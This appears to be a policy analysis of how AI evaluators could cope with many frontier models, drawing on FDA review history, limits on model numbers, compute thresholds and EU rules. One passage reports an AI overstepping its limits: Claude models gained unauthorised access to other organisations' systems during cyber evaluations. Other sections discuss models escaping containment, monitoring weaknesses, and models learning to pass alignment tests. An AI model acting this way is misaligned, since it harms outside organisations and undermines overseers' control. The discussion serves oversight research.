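The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it in the United States. Companies that applied in 1987 waited an average of 33 months, according to GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (1995). In 1988, AIDS activists demonstrated outside the FDA's headquarters over the delays. By 1992, the average wait for new applications had fallen to 19 months.

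In 1992, Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which let the FDA charge companies for reviews, starting at $100,000 for an application that included clinical data. In return, the agency agreed to decide on most priority drugs within six months and on most others within twelve, a limit it later cut to ten. A decision could be a refusal or a request for more information. Congress also required the FDA to keep spending a minimum amount of its ordinary budget on drug reviews, so that fees would add to that money instead of replacing it.

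GAO's *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times* (2002) found that the FDA increased its number of reviewers by 77% in the first eight years of user fees. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. More staff probably explains a lot of the improvement since the 1980s, but fees can't explain all of it, because approval times began to fall before the FDA could have hired many people with fee money. In *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003), Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues found that the number of reviewers mattered more than whether fees or taxes paid for them.

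Drug companies paid the fees and may have passed some of the cost on to buyers. As the FDA protected its spending on drug reviews, its other activities received a smaller share of its money and staff. Small banks similarly lost supervisory hours when the Federal Reserve turned its attention to large ones.

Patients got useful drugs sooner, but also some unsafe ones. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access under the fee laws had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. To set an extreme upper limit on the harm, they counted all the damage done by drugs from the period that companies later withdrew for safety reasons, and got about 56,000 years. By this estimate, buying capacity was clearly worthwhile, even if faster reviews caused all of that harm.

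### What happened just before the deadlines

The deadlines that came with the fees may have had a cost of their own. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that FDA approvals had begun to bunch in the weeks just before a deadline. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before their deadline with drugs approved at other times:

| Later problem | Odds compared with other drugs | 95% confidence interval |
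|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are very wide because few drugs had these problems. Three FDA employees, Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple, objected in a letter to the same journal that the data contained errors and that the FDA's own records didn't support the conclusion. Carpenter stood by the result. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), he and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. They also found signs that deadlines cut short the last stage of discussion within the FDA.

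Haste is a plausible explanation for this pattern, but the difficulty of some drugs could also explain it. Reviewers can approve an obviously good drug early, but may need until the deadline to decide on a doubtful one. Drugs approved at the last minute would then have more problems even if nobody had rushed. The bunching of approvals is much harder to explain without the deadlines.

This matters for the 30-day American review of AI models and the NRC's 18-month target. A deadline can prevent a long queue, but reviewers who cannot finish in time and are unwilling to refuse approval will approve some products after less checking than they wanted. Having more models to test would reduce the depth of review in the same way.

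### Clearing the generic-drug backlog

The 1992 fees didn't cover generic drugs. By October 2012 the FDA had 2,866 generic applications waiting, and 1,873 requests to change products it had already approved. Manufacturers agreed to pay about $300 million a year, and the FDA promised to act on 90% of the backlog within five years.

The FDA beat that target. GAO's *Generic Drug User Fees* (2017) found that the agency had acted on 92% of the waiting applications by the end of 2016. The average time for a first review fell from 26 months for applications submitted in fiscal year 2013 to about 14 months for those submitted in fiscal year 2015.

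However, the FDA often acted on an application by sending it back. In *Generic Drug Applications* (2019), GAO found that the FDA approved only 12% of generic applications at the first attempt in the three years to September 2017. Each resubmission took up more of reviewers' time. The fee plan also assumed about 750 new applications a year, but companies submitted nearly 1,500 in fiscal year 2014. The FDA still cleared the old applications because it had enough money to keep hiring.

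As of 2026, fees pay for well over half of the FDA's work on human drugs. The fee for a new drug application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in the year to September 2026, and the current fee agreement expires in September 2027. Fees haven't fully protected the agency from political decisions. In 2025 the government announced cuts of about 3,500 FDA jobs, although it said it would spare drug reviewers. The same year, in another attempt to shorten its reviews, the FDA introduced vouchers for some companies, promising them a decision within one to two months.

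### Who paid, and whether fewer designs helped

| Response | Where regulators used or planned it | Who bore most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Make applicants wait | New aviation businesses, medicines before 1992 | Applicants, and the customers or patients waiting for them |
| Limit entrants | British reactor designs | The vendor left out, had ministers gone ahead |
| Delegate | Boeing aircraft | Passengers and crew when the checks failed |
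| Buy capacity | New and generic medicines | Manufacturers, and other parts of the FDA |

Paying for more review capacity has the best record of the four. The FDA shortened its waits without limiting the number of medicines, and the estimated gains to patients were larger than the harm. But the FDA had a law that kept products off the market until their makers had paid the fees and passed review. AI evaluators that charged fees today would not have such a law.

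None of these cases shows that having fewer designs produced better review, though NuScale's comes closest. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the independent panel that checks the work of NRC staff, examined NuScale's design very broadly. NuScale said this had worked only because the committee had no other advanced reactor to review, and warned that the same approach could cause delays once several designs arrived together. This supports the premise that more designs mean shallower reviews or longer waits.

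But NuScale also thought the committee's review was "unnecessarily broad and burdensome", and it had an obvious interest in a lighter one. The NRC's staff replied that the committee had already begun to focus on the topics that mattered most for risk, and should do so more. If the committee can drop the less important topics without missing anything serious, it could review several designs about as well as one.

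The 737 MAX is evidence that having few products to review does not ensure that a regulator reviews them well. Boeing has been the only American manufacturer of large airliners since it merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997, and it brings out a new model only every few years. The FAA therefore had few large airliners to certify and many years to get to know the company. It still missed a fatal fault in the MAX, an updated version of an aircraft it first certified in 1967. Overseeing only one large manufacturer may even have made the FAA more dependent on it, because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft far better than anyone the agency could easily hire.

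## What a limit on the number of models would and would not change

Boeing and McDonnell Douglas merged for reasons other than saving FAA inspectors' time, but several writers on AI have proposed or examined measures that would deliberately reduce the number of frontier models or developers. Most of these writers mainly want to keep dangerous models off the market or slow a race between companies, rather than address a shortage of evaluators. The argument that these measures would let evaluators test the remaining models in more depth is therefore mostly a reconstruction. Altman came closest to making it outright in his 2023 answer to the Senate.

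### Four ways to have fewer models

A government could require developers to get a licence before they train a frontier model, publish its weights, or offer access to it through an API. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines these options under American law. Mark and Scher expect such rules to survive in court, partly because the constitutional right to free speech probably doesn't cover weights. But Congress would have to pass a new law, and the procedures agencies must follow may be too slow for AI. Their proposal is meant to stop dangerous models and doesn't limit how many safe ones a developer may release.

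Licensing could worsen the shortage of evaluators at first, because every model above the threshold would need a review. Suppose a review takes 20 team-weeks and the government has 100 team-weeks a year. It can review five models a year, so if developers submit twenty, fifteen have to wait. Reviewers could remain thorough only by delaying models, as the FDA's backlog once delayed medicines.

Governments could merge the leading efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, into a single project. The American government might not need to nationalise any companies to do this. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how the president might use the Defense Production Act to direct scarce computing hardware to a government project, leaving companies too little to train frontier models. Experts disagree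 about how likely this is.

Forethought tentatively opposes a single Western project, though it expects one to reduce racing between Western companies and leave fewer security systems to defend. It also expects that fewer people outside the project would have the expertise and incentive to expose malpractice, and that no Western rival would be scrutinising the project's systems. Forethought notes that government attention is limited, since there is only one president, but its conclusion is nearly the opposite of the capacity argument's. If there are fewer projects, it expects the government to become more closely involved in each one, and so less independent of it.

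A single project could still produce many models. To spread power more widely, Forethought suggests that the project could let many companies fine-tune its models and compete to sell access to them. Evaluators would then deal with one developer but might have to test dozens of products.

The project could also be international. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines whether governments should build AGI together, and Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English. Forethought describes both as work in progress.

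A government could ban developers from publishing the weights of their most capable models. This would prevent new derivatives of those models, but developers could still offer the same models through apps, so the number of frontier models might not change.

Existing developers could release models less often, which would reduce the number of models without reducing the number of developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar proposal. He wants companies to slow the improvement of AI capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". This is close to the capacity argument, but he is asking for slower progress rather than fewer models, so a company could follow his advice and still sell many slightly different versions.

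Karpf writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's essay. Karpf agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but questions whether the industry should regulate itself, especially on the advice of the company that was winning the race. In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

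Slower releases would give evaluators more time to test each version. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each released four new versions a year instead of eight, a government could review every version for 60 days instead of 30 while still running about two reviews at a time. But each version might also differ more from the last and so need more testing.

Slower training doesn't necessarily lead to slower releases. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing their reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI still released GPT-6.1 four days after the essay was published, and GPT-6.2 came 50 days after that, which was the company's median interval between releases for the year. The slowdown may take longer to affect release dates.

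| Measure | Number of developers | Number of released models | Effect before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | Could fall | Could fall | Only if training needs a licence |
| Single project | One among the countries taking part | Could stay high | Depends on the project's own rules |
| Limits on open weights | Unchanged | Could stay the same, with fewer derivatives | None |
| Slower release | Unchanged | Falls | None, unless training slows too |

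### Models from other countries

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, oppose most attempts to restrict who may build powerful AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they group licences, export controls and bans on open weights as "nonproliferation". They accept that nonproliferation appeals to people who expect AI to become superintelligent, because governments could monitor a handful of developers. But they don't think governments could keep the number that small. Many organisations have published their code, data and training methods, and the cost of training a leading model is insignificant for a rich state. Costs also keep falling, so a government would have to monitor more and more data centres.

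They add that a limit would leave society more vulnerable if the limit failed. A government that relied on keeping powerful models scarce might neglect other defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or helping hospitals fix their software. It would then be badly prepared if someone stole a model's weights or found a much cheaper way to train one. Fewer models would also leave more users exposed to the same fault.

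Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, compares AI with nuclear weapons. Inspectors can partly control the spread of nuclear weapons because making them requires enriched uranium, but AI has no physical bottleneck that is as hard to get around. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the most capable models are at most a few months ahead of what is publicly available. To enforce a real limit, governments would have to restrict open weights and even ordinary paid access to capable models. Kapoor and Narayanan challenge supporters of restrictions to say where the restrictions would stop, for example whether they would also cover AI researchers' travel.

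A lead of a few months can still be useful. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that good voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. Recent open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in UK AISI's cyber tests. If a country's closed models were the only ones with a dangerous new hacking ability, limiting their release could give software companies roughly that long to find and fix flaws in their products first.

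A limit achieves less if it applies in only one country. In the earlier calculation, suppose eight of the twenty models come from abroad and the limit cuts the other twelve to three. Evaluators can then spend about nine team-weeks on each of the eleven remaining models.

| | Models | Share of use exposed | Chance of at least one undetected faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 20 | 12.1% | 92% |
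| Limit on domestic models only | 11 | 8.1% | 60% |
| Limit on all models | 5 | 2.7% | 13% |

The domestic limit reduces average exposure less than half as much as a worldwide limit would. It does even less against attackers, who will usually find a faulty model somewhere. The figures assume that people use all the remaining models equally. If foreign models were riskier and the limit drove domestic users to them, exposure could fall less or even rise.

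Evaluators can test foreign open-weight models for as long as they like without asking permission, limited only by their own staff and computing power. But they can't count on a foreign developer to fix a fault, so finding faults is useful mainly for warning those who might be attacked.

### Harm before release

A rule that allowed OpenAI only one release a year would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was still testing its models.

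Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. The same outside partner had built all four tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

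These incidents were hard to find even with only one company to examine. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of them. While collecting material for METR, staff discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained the fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. At ten minutes each, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 770 years to read them. Evaluators at Anthropic would face the same problem under any limit that left the company in business.

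Some of the most capable models are released only after months, or never. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers an internal model called Model 2, which in mid-July was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. The report also judges that misaligned models, those with aims their developer didn't intend, are more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through customers' use. If so, a limit on releases would do little to prevent the more likely kind of catastrophe.

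A limit on training would do more, because a developer that needed a licence to start training would have fewer unreleased models to test and use. Each of those models could still escape its test environment. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter containment and monitoring all help, but that it is hard for people to securely contain something much smarter than they are.

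These incidents also count against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. In their 2025 essay, they called catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discussed, and argued that companies would notice a badly behaved system in less important work before trusting it with serious decisions. In 2026, models attacked real organisations while doing that less important work. But both companies responded by slowing some training, and Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted roughly this kind of correction after early failures.

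### What METR learned by studying one developer

The case for fewer models assumes that evaluators learn much more when they can study each one closely. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give some idea of what closer study achieves:

| METR's review | Information METR had | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026, on AI automating research | The report, other non-public material and METR's own tests | Catastrophic risk very low, but the report's evidence didn't establish this |
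| October 2026, on misalignment | The internal version of the report only | Catastrophic risk probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough |
| November 2026, on AI automating research | A private version of the report and extensive other data | Catastrophic risk low, but the models may have crossed an early-warning threshold |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing and METR didn't change its conclusions. METR had received more material a year earlier for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

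Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training, so this reassurance will weaken as models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the assessment's methods would have revealed a higher risk. Even a little private information, in the form of examples missing from the public version, made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared.

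METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, is a better test of depth because Anthropic provided extensive internal data, whereas METR had seen very little in October. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator with only the public report might well have missed this.

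But more access didn't remove the uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, says that much of the important evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure what to make of it. Outsiders can't easily judge for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other developers advance faster. A company with fewer rivals would have less need for such secrecy, which is a small point in favour of concentration.

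Cotra gives a more basic reason why extra time may not settle the matter. Researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies report their models' scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Until better methods exist, an evaluator who spends twice as long with a model may just collect more evidence that is equally ambiguous.

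Sometimes the useful evidence comes from outside the developer. In its May review, METR (2026) said that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's report. The report relied partly on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because its own tests, and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating research in any important field, suggested that the model couldn't do so.

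### Fewer companies to deal with

Having fewer developers would save evaluators some administration. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists six outside organisations that evaluated frontier models. If each made a separate agreement with every developer, they would need 30 agreements for five developers and 12 for two. But the paper also proposes a consortium to coordinate evaluators and developers. If the six evaluators and all five developers dealt only with the consortium, 11 agreements would be enough.

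Having fewer developers reduces the number of evaluation staff needed more when evaluators work inside companies. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, along with company computers and office space, according to Kanehiro Akinai (2026) of the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun. Amodei wants every frontier company to accept such a team. METR has about 35 employees, and placing six at each of five companies would take 30 of them, while placing six at each of two would take 12. This is probably the best argument that fewer developers would help, although other evaluators could also supply teams.

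But evaluators would depend more on each company that remained. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors because Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. He also objects that some METR staff have close social ties to AI company employees, and that METR accepts free use of companies' models, though it refuses cash payment. None of this shows that METR has softened a conclusion, and its criticisms of Anthropic's reports suggest it has not. Still, an evaluator shut out by one of five developers can continue with the other four, but if there were only one project, it would have no other developer to work with.

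Evaluators would also have fewer models to compare. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR assess the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. An evaluator with access to several companies can tell whether one company's weak monitoring is normal for the industry or a problem its competitors have already fixed. AISI could measure how much stronger one model's safeguards were than another's only because it had tested both.

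Limits on open weights would prevent another kind of comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if only a few companies can build leading models, only those companies' researchers will have the deep access that safety research needs. Goyal and colleagues, for example, ran their lie-detection experiments on open-weight models. With closed models, they would have had to ask developers for the access whose value they were trying to measure.

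## Compute and capability thresholds for deciding which models to test

Evaluators can also reduce their workload without reducing the number of models, by testing only those above a threshold. Most laws with such a threshold base it on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

### Estimating training compute

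For a language model, training compute is roughly:

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token (a multiplication and an addition) and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimates 3.8 × 10^25 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is about that size. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only those parameters count.

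A developer can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the training run. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 990 trillion operations a second. At 40% of that speed, about 10,500 chips would need 100 days to reach 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The chips would cost $250 million to $500 million, including servers and networking, at the prices in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission, recommends that developers report both estimates, because a large difference would suggest an error or a false report.

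Developers decide all these quantities before training starts, so a regulator can apply the filter before the model exists. The filter costs the regulator very little and exempts most small companies. Erben and colleagues see it as a way to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which evaluators can then examine properly.

### The legal lines

| Rule | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, or a decision by the Commission | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, protect it from theft |
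| EU rule for modifiers | A modification that takes more than a third of the original model's training compute | A developer's duties, limited to the modification |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP, with stricter duties if annual revenue also exceeds $500 million | Publish safety information and report incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Close to California's | Similar |

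New York amended the RAISE Act in early 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Neither state requires a government institute to test models that exceed its threshold, so these laws add little directly to evaluators' work.

The EU's 10^25 line creates a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how a developer can rebut the presumption:

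1. The developer estimates the compute before the main training run. If the total will exceed 10^25, it must notify the Commission within two weeks.
2. It can include evidence that the model won't match the most advanced ones, such as actual or predicted test scores. It can't escape by arguing that its safeguards make a capable model safe.
3. The Commission decides whether the evidence clearly undermines the presumption. The developer's duties continue in the meantime.

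The most advanced models keep improving, so the provider of a model trained with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP has a better chance of rebutting the presumption each year. But Commission staff have to read every rebuttal, which takes time they could spend on stronger models.

The Commission treats everything a developer does after the main training run as work on the same model. If several of OpenAI's eight versions in the year to November 2026 came from the same run, they would count as one model in Europe. The developer must still assess the risks throughout the model's life.

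The one-third rule applies only when someone other than the original developer modifies the model. For the model in the worked estimate, the modification would have to use more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold at which a new model comes under the systemic-risk rules. If the modifier can't find out how much compute was used to train the original model, and that model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, the AI Office assumed when it drafted the rule that no existing modification would reach that threshold. The rule therefore excludes almost all derivatives.

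The EU's main threshold was still 10^25 floating-point operations on 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, though the Commission must update the figure when technology requires it. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported. A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that the Commission hadn't committed to a change.

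### How many models cross each line

Epoch has identified 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the newest from mid-2025, and another 22 that may have passed that threshold. Its published estimates put three models, Grok-3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, above 10^26 FLOP.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. They start with total AI compute, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year. They assume that 40% of it will go into training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide this share between large and small models following the 2017 to 2023 pattern. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of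 the largest.

Epoch's forecast first estimates the compute used in the largest training run by multiplying the investment in the run, the computing power each dollar buys, and the run's length. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year and uses $200 billion of hardware by 2030. The forecast then assumes that the sizes of other models relative to the largest will mostly follow the historical pattern.

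| Forecast of models above 10^26 FLOP | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch, start of 2027 | About 30 | 10 to 80 |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch, 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |

Epoch's ranges run from its conservative scenario to its aggressive one, while Kumar and Manning's range is a 90% confidence interval. Both forecasts rely on a database of notable models, so they probably undercount less famous models.

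The known number of models above 10^26 is so far well below Epoch AI's median forecast, which was about ten by the start of 2026. The largest training run Epoch knows of is still Grok 4's, from July 2025, even though the largest runs had been growing about fivefold a year. But companies have become more secretive. As of August 2026, Epoch had no compute estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 or the other leading American models of that year. Secrecy could easily explain the whole shortfall, so the forecasts may still be about right.

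Even published estimates of training compute can be far off. Epoch AI's *AI Models* labels its least certain estimates "speculative", meaning they could be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction. Its estimate for GPT-5, 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is speculative, so the true figure could be anywhere from 2 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold, to 2 × 10^27, far above California's. OpenAI knows the real number, but regulators have to trust what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that neither the EU nor the US had an independent technical way to check those reports.

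### Strong models below the line

Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single capability score:

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Possible error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10-fold | 141.8 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 30-fold | 147.1 |
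| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 30-fold | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 10-fold | 146.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 10-fold | 149.7 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scores about the same as Grok 4 with an estimated less than a hundredth of the compute. The two compute estimates would have to be badly wrong in opposite directions to close that gap. By these estimates, the EU's compute threshold covers Claude 3.7 Sonnet but not DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much more capable open-weight model. The Commission could still designate DeepSeek-V4-Pro individually, but only after concluding that its capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

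Better training methods explain part of the difference. Published estimates suggest that these methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. If a model needed 10^25 FLOP in 2023, an equally capable model would need between 7 × 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026.

A developer can also use distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers. The small model gains from the large one's training without repeating it. Erben and colleagues propose counting all computation that directly contributes to a model's parameters unless a specific exclusion applies, but they warn that each new technique will make this definition harder to apply. The definition is even harder to apply when the larger model belongs to another company, because the small model's developer may not know how much compute the larger one took to train.

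Training-compute thresholds have a different gap when it comes to inference compute. A larger token budget lets a model do much longer tasks with no further training, as in UK AISI's cyber tests. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing thresholds and found that none imposes duties based on inference compute. It also lists other ways to reach frontier capability below a training-compute threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and reusing parts of existing models.

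Erben and colleagues report that compute correlates with results across many tasks but doesn't reliably predict results on a single one. This is a serious weakness because evaluators worry about specific abilities, such as helping to build a biological weapon. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a training-compute threshold works only if models below it stay harmless and dangerous ones need large computer clusters that governments can monitor. Developers may also learn to spread a large training run over many small clusters.

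Compute is still a useful filter, because the largest models are more likely than others to have abilities nobody has seen before, and no other measure is available so early. But a model that took less than 10^25 FLOP to train is not necessarily safe.

### Fixed lines, moving lines and tests of ability

A moving compute threshold could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that such a threshold would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. A capability threshold would instead cover models that reach a set level on tests, as the secret cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is meant to do. If the threshold were, for example, GPT-5's score on Epoch's index, it would have covered at least 24 models released between August 2025 and mid-June 2026, or about 28 a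 year, counting OpenAI's Pro versions separately.

The table shows how much testing each rule would require, assuming, as before, six team-weeks for light tests and 28 for a full evaluation.

| Line | New models a year | Team-weeks for light tests | Team-weeks for full evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^25 FLOP | 37 | 222 | 1,036 |
| Capability score of GPT-5 | 28 | 168 | 784 |
| Fixed at 10^26 FLOP | 22 | 132 | 616 |
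| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 15 | 90 | 420 |

For the fixed thresholds, the number of models is the average yearly increase from April 2025 to the end of 2028 in Kumar and Manning's median forecast. They expect the increase to grow each year, so there would be more models to test in the later years. By the earlier estimate, AISI has 132 to 220 team-weeks a year for testing particular models. That is enough to lightly test every model above any of these thresholds except the lowest, but not enough to fully evaluate them all at any threshold.

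A **fixed compute threshold** is the easiest kind to understand but the hardest to keep useful. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP, partly to keep the number of models regulators must assess manageable. By Epoch's estimate, that would have excluded GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model at release. Keeping the threshold at 10^25 covers more of the dangerous models, but it also covers a growing number of ordinary ones and still excludes DeepSeek's.

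**A threshold that rises with the largest training run** keeps the testing workload steady by dropping models that may be just as dangerous as before. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, the threshold rises 25-fold in two years. Over the same period, better methods would reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 28. A new model as capable as one at today's threshold could then be 80 to 700 times below the new threshold, and nobody would have to test it. This is reasonable if society has learned to cope with that level of capability, for example by fixing the software flaws such models can find. It's a bad rule for biological weapons if defences haven't improved. Regulators also need to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may keep secret.

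A capability threshold would catch an efficient model that both kinds of compute threshold miss. But each model must be tested to see whether it qualifies, so the rule saves time only if that test is quick. Developers could run the test themselves, but some might put little effort into drawing out a model's abilities. The choice of score also greatly affects which models qualify. With a threshold of 155 instead of 150, at least ten models would qualify, all from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and none with open weights. A general score can also miss a model that is mediocre at most things but excellent at one dangerous thing.

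**A rule for developers** avoids these problems by covering a company and all its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that there are five to ten American frontier firms, which suggests that few audits would be needed, and auditors could also examine unreleased models. But they would still have to choose which of a company's models to test. A rule based on revenue would also miss a new company with a powerful model and few sales. California's stricter duties depend on both revenue and compute, and by Epoch's estimate DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls below the compute threshold, so it would be exempt regardless of DeepSeek's revenue.

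Evaluators can combine these approaches. Suppose AISI used a moving compute threshold to find 15 models a year, tested them all lightly and gave the five most worrying a full evaluation. That would take 200 team-weeks. At the upper estimate of its capacity, AISI would have 20 team-weeks left, which it could use for light tests of three models below the threshold, perhaps efficient open-weight models such as DeepSeek's.

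## Relying on the evaluation of an earlier, similar model

Evaluators who have tested one model in depth may need only light tests for its close relatives. OpenAI's eight version numbers in the year to November 2026 covered 26 named models. By the earlier estimates, full evaluations of all 26 would take 728 team-weeks. Fully evaluating one model under each version number and lightly testing the other 18 would take 332 team-weeks, and OpenAI wouldn't have to make fewer models. But testing this one developer's models would still take more than UK AISI's estimated capacity of 132 to 220 team-weeks a year.

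The method also depends on the models really being similar, which someone has to judge without a full evaluation.

### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" rule

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a detailed test of similarity. Following the Code is one way developers can comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin enforcing the rules behind the Code on 2 August 2026.

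The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the relevant part of the Code, covers models with systemic risk, mainly those above the EU's compute threshold. Before releasing one, the developer must identify its risks, test it, bring in independent evaluators and decide whether the risks are acceptable. It can skip some of this work if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, the safe reference model. The reference model has to meet three conditions:

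1. It has gone through the full process, the developer found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received the report. Models already on the market when the Code came out in July 2025 don't need to meet this condition.
2. The developer knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models, and for other companies' models if the developer has the weights and everything else a full assessment would need.
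3. There is no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The developer then compares the new model with the reference model, separately for each risk. A model could therefore count as similar for biological weapons but not for hacking. It passes if:

1. The developer can't reasonably foresee a materially different way for it to cause the harm.
2. It scores no higher on up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks of both general ability and the specific dangerous ability. The developer can ignore measurement error and gains too small to affect the risk.
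3. It has no known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

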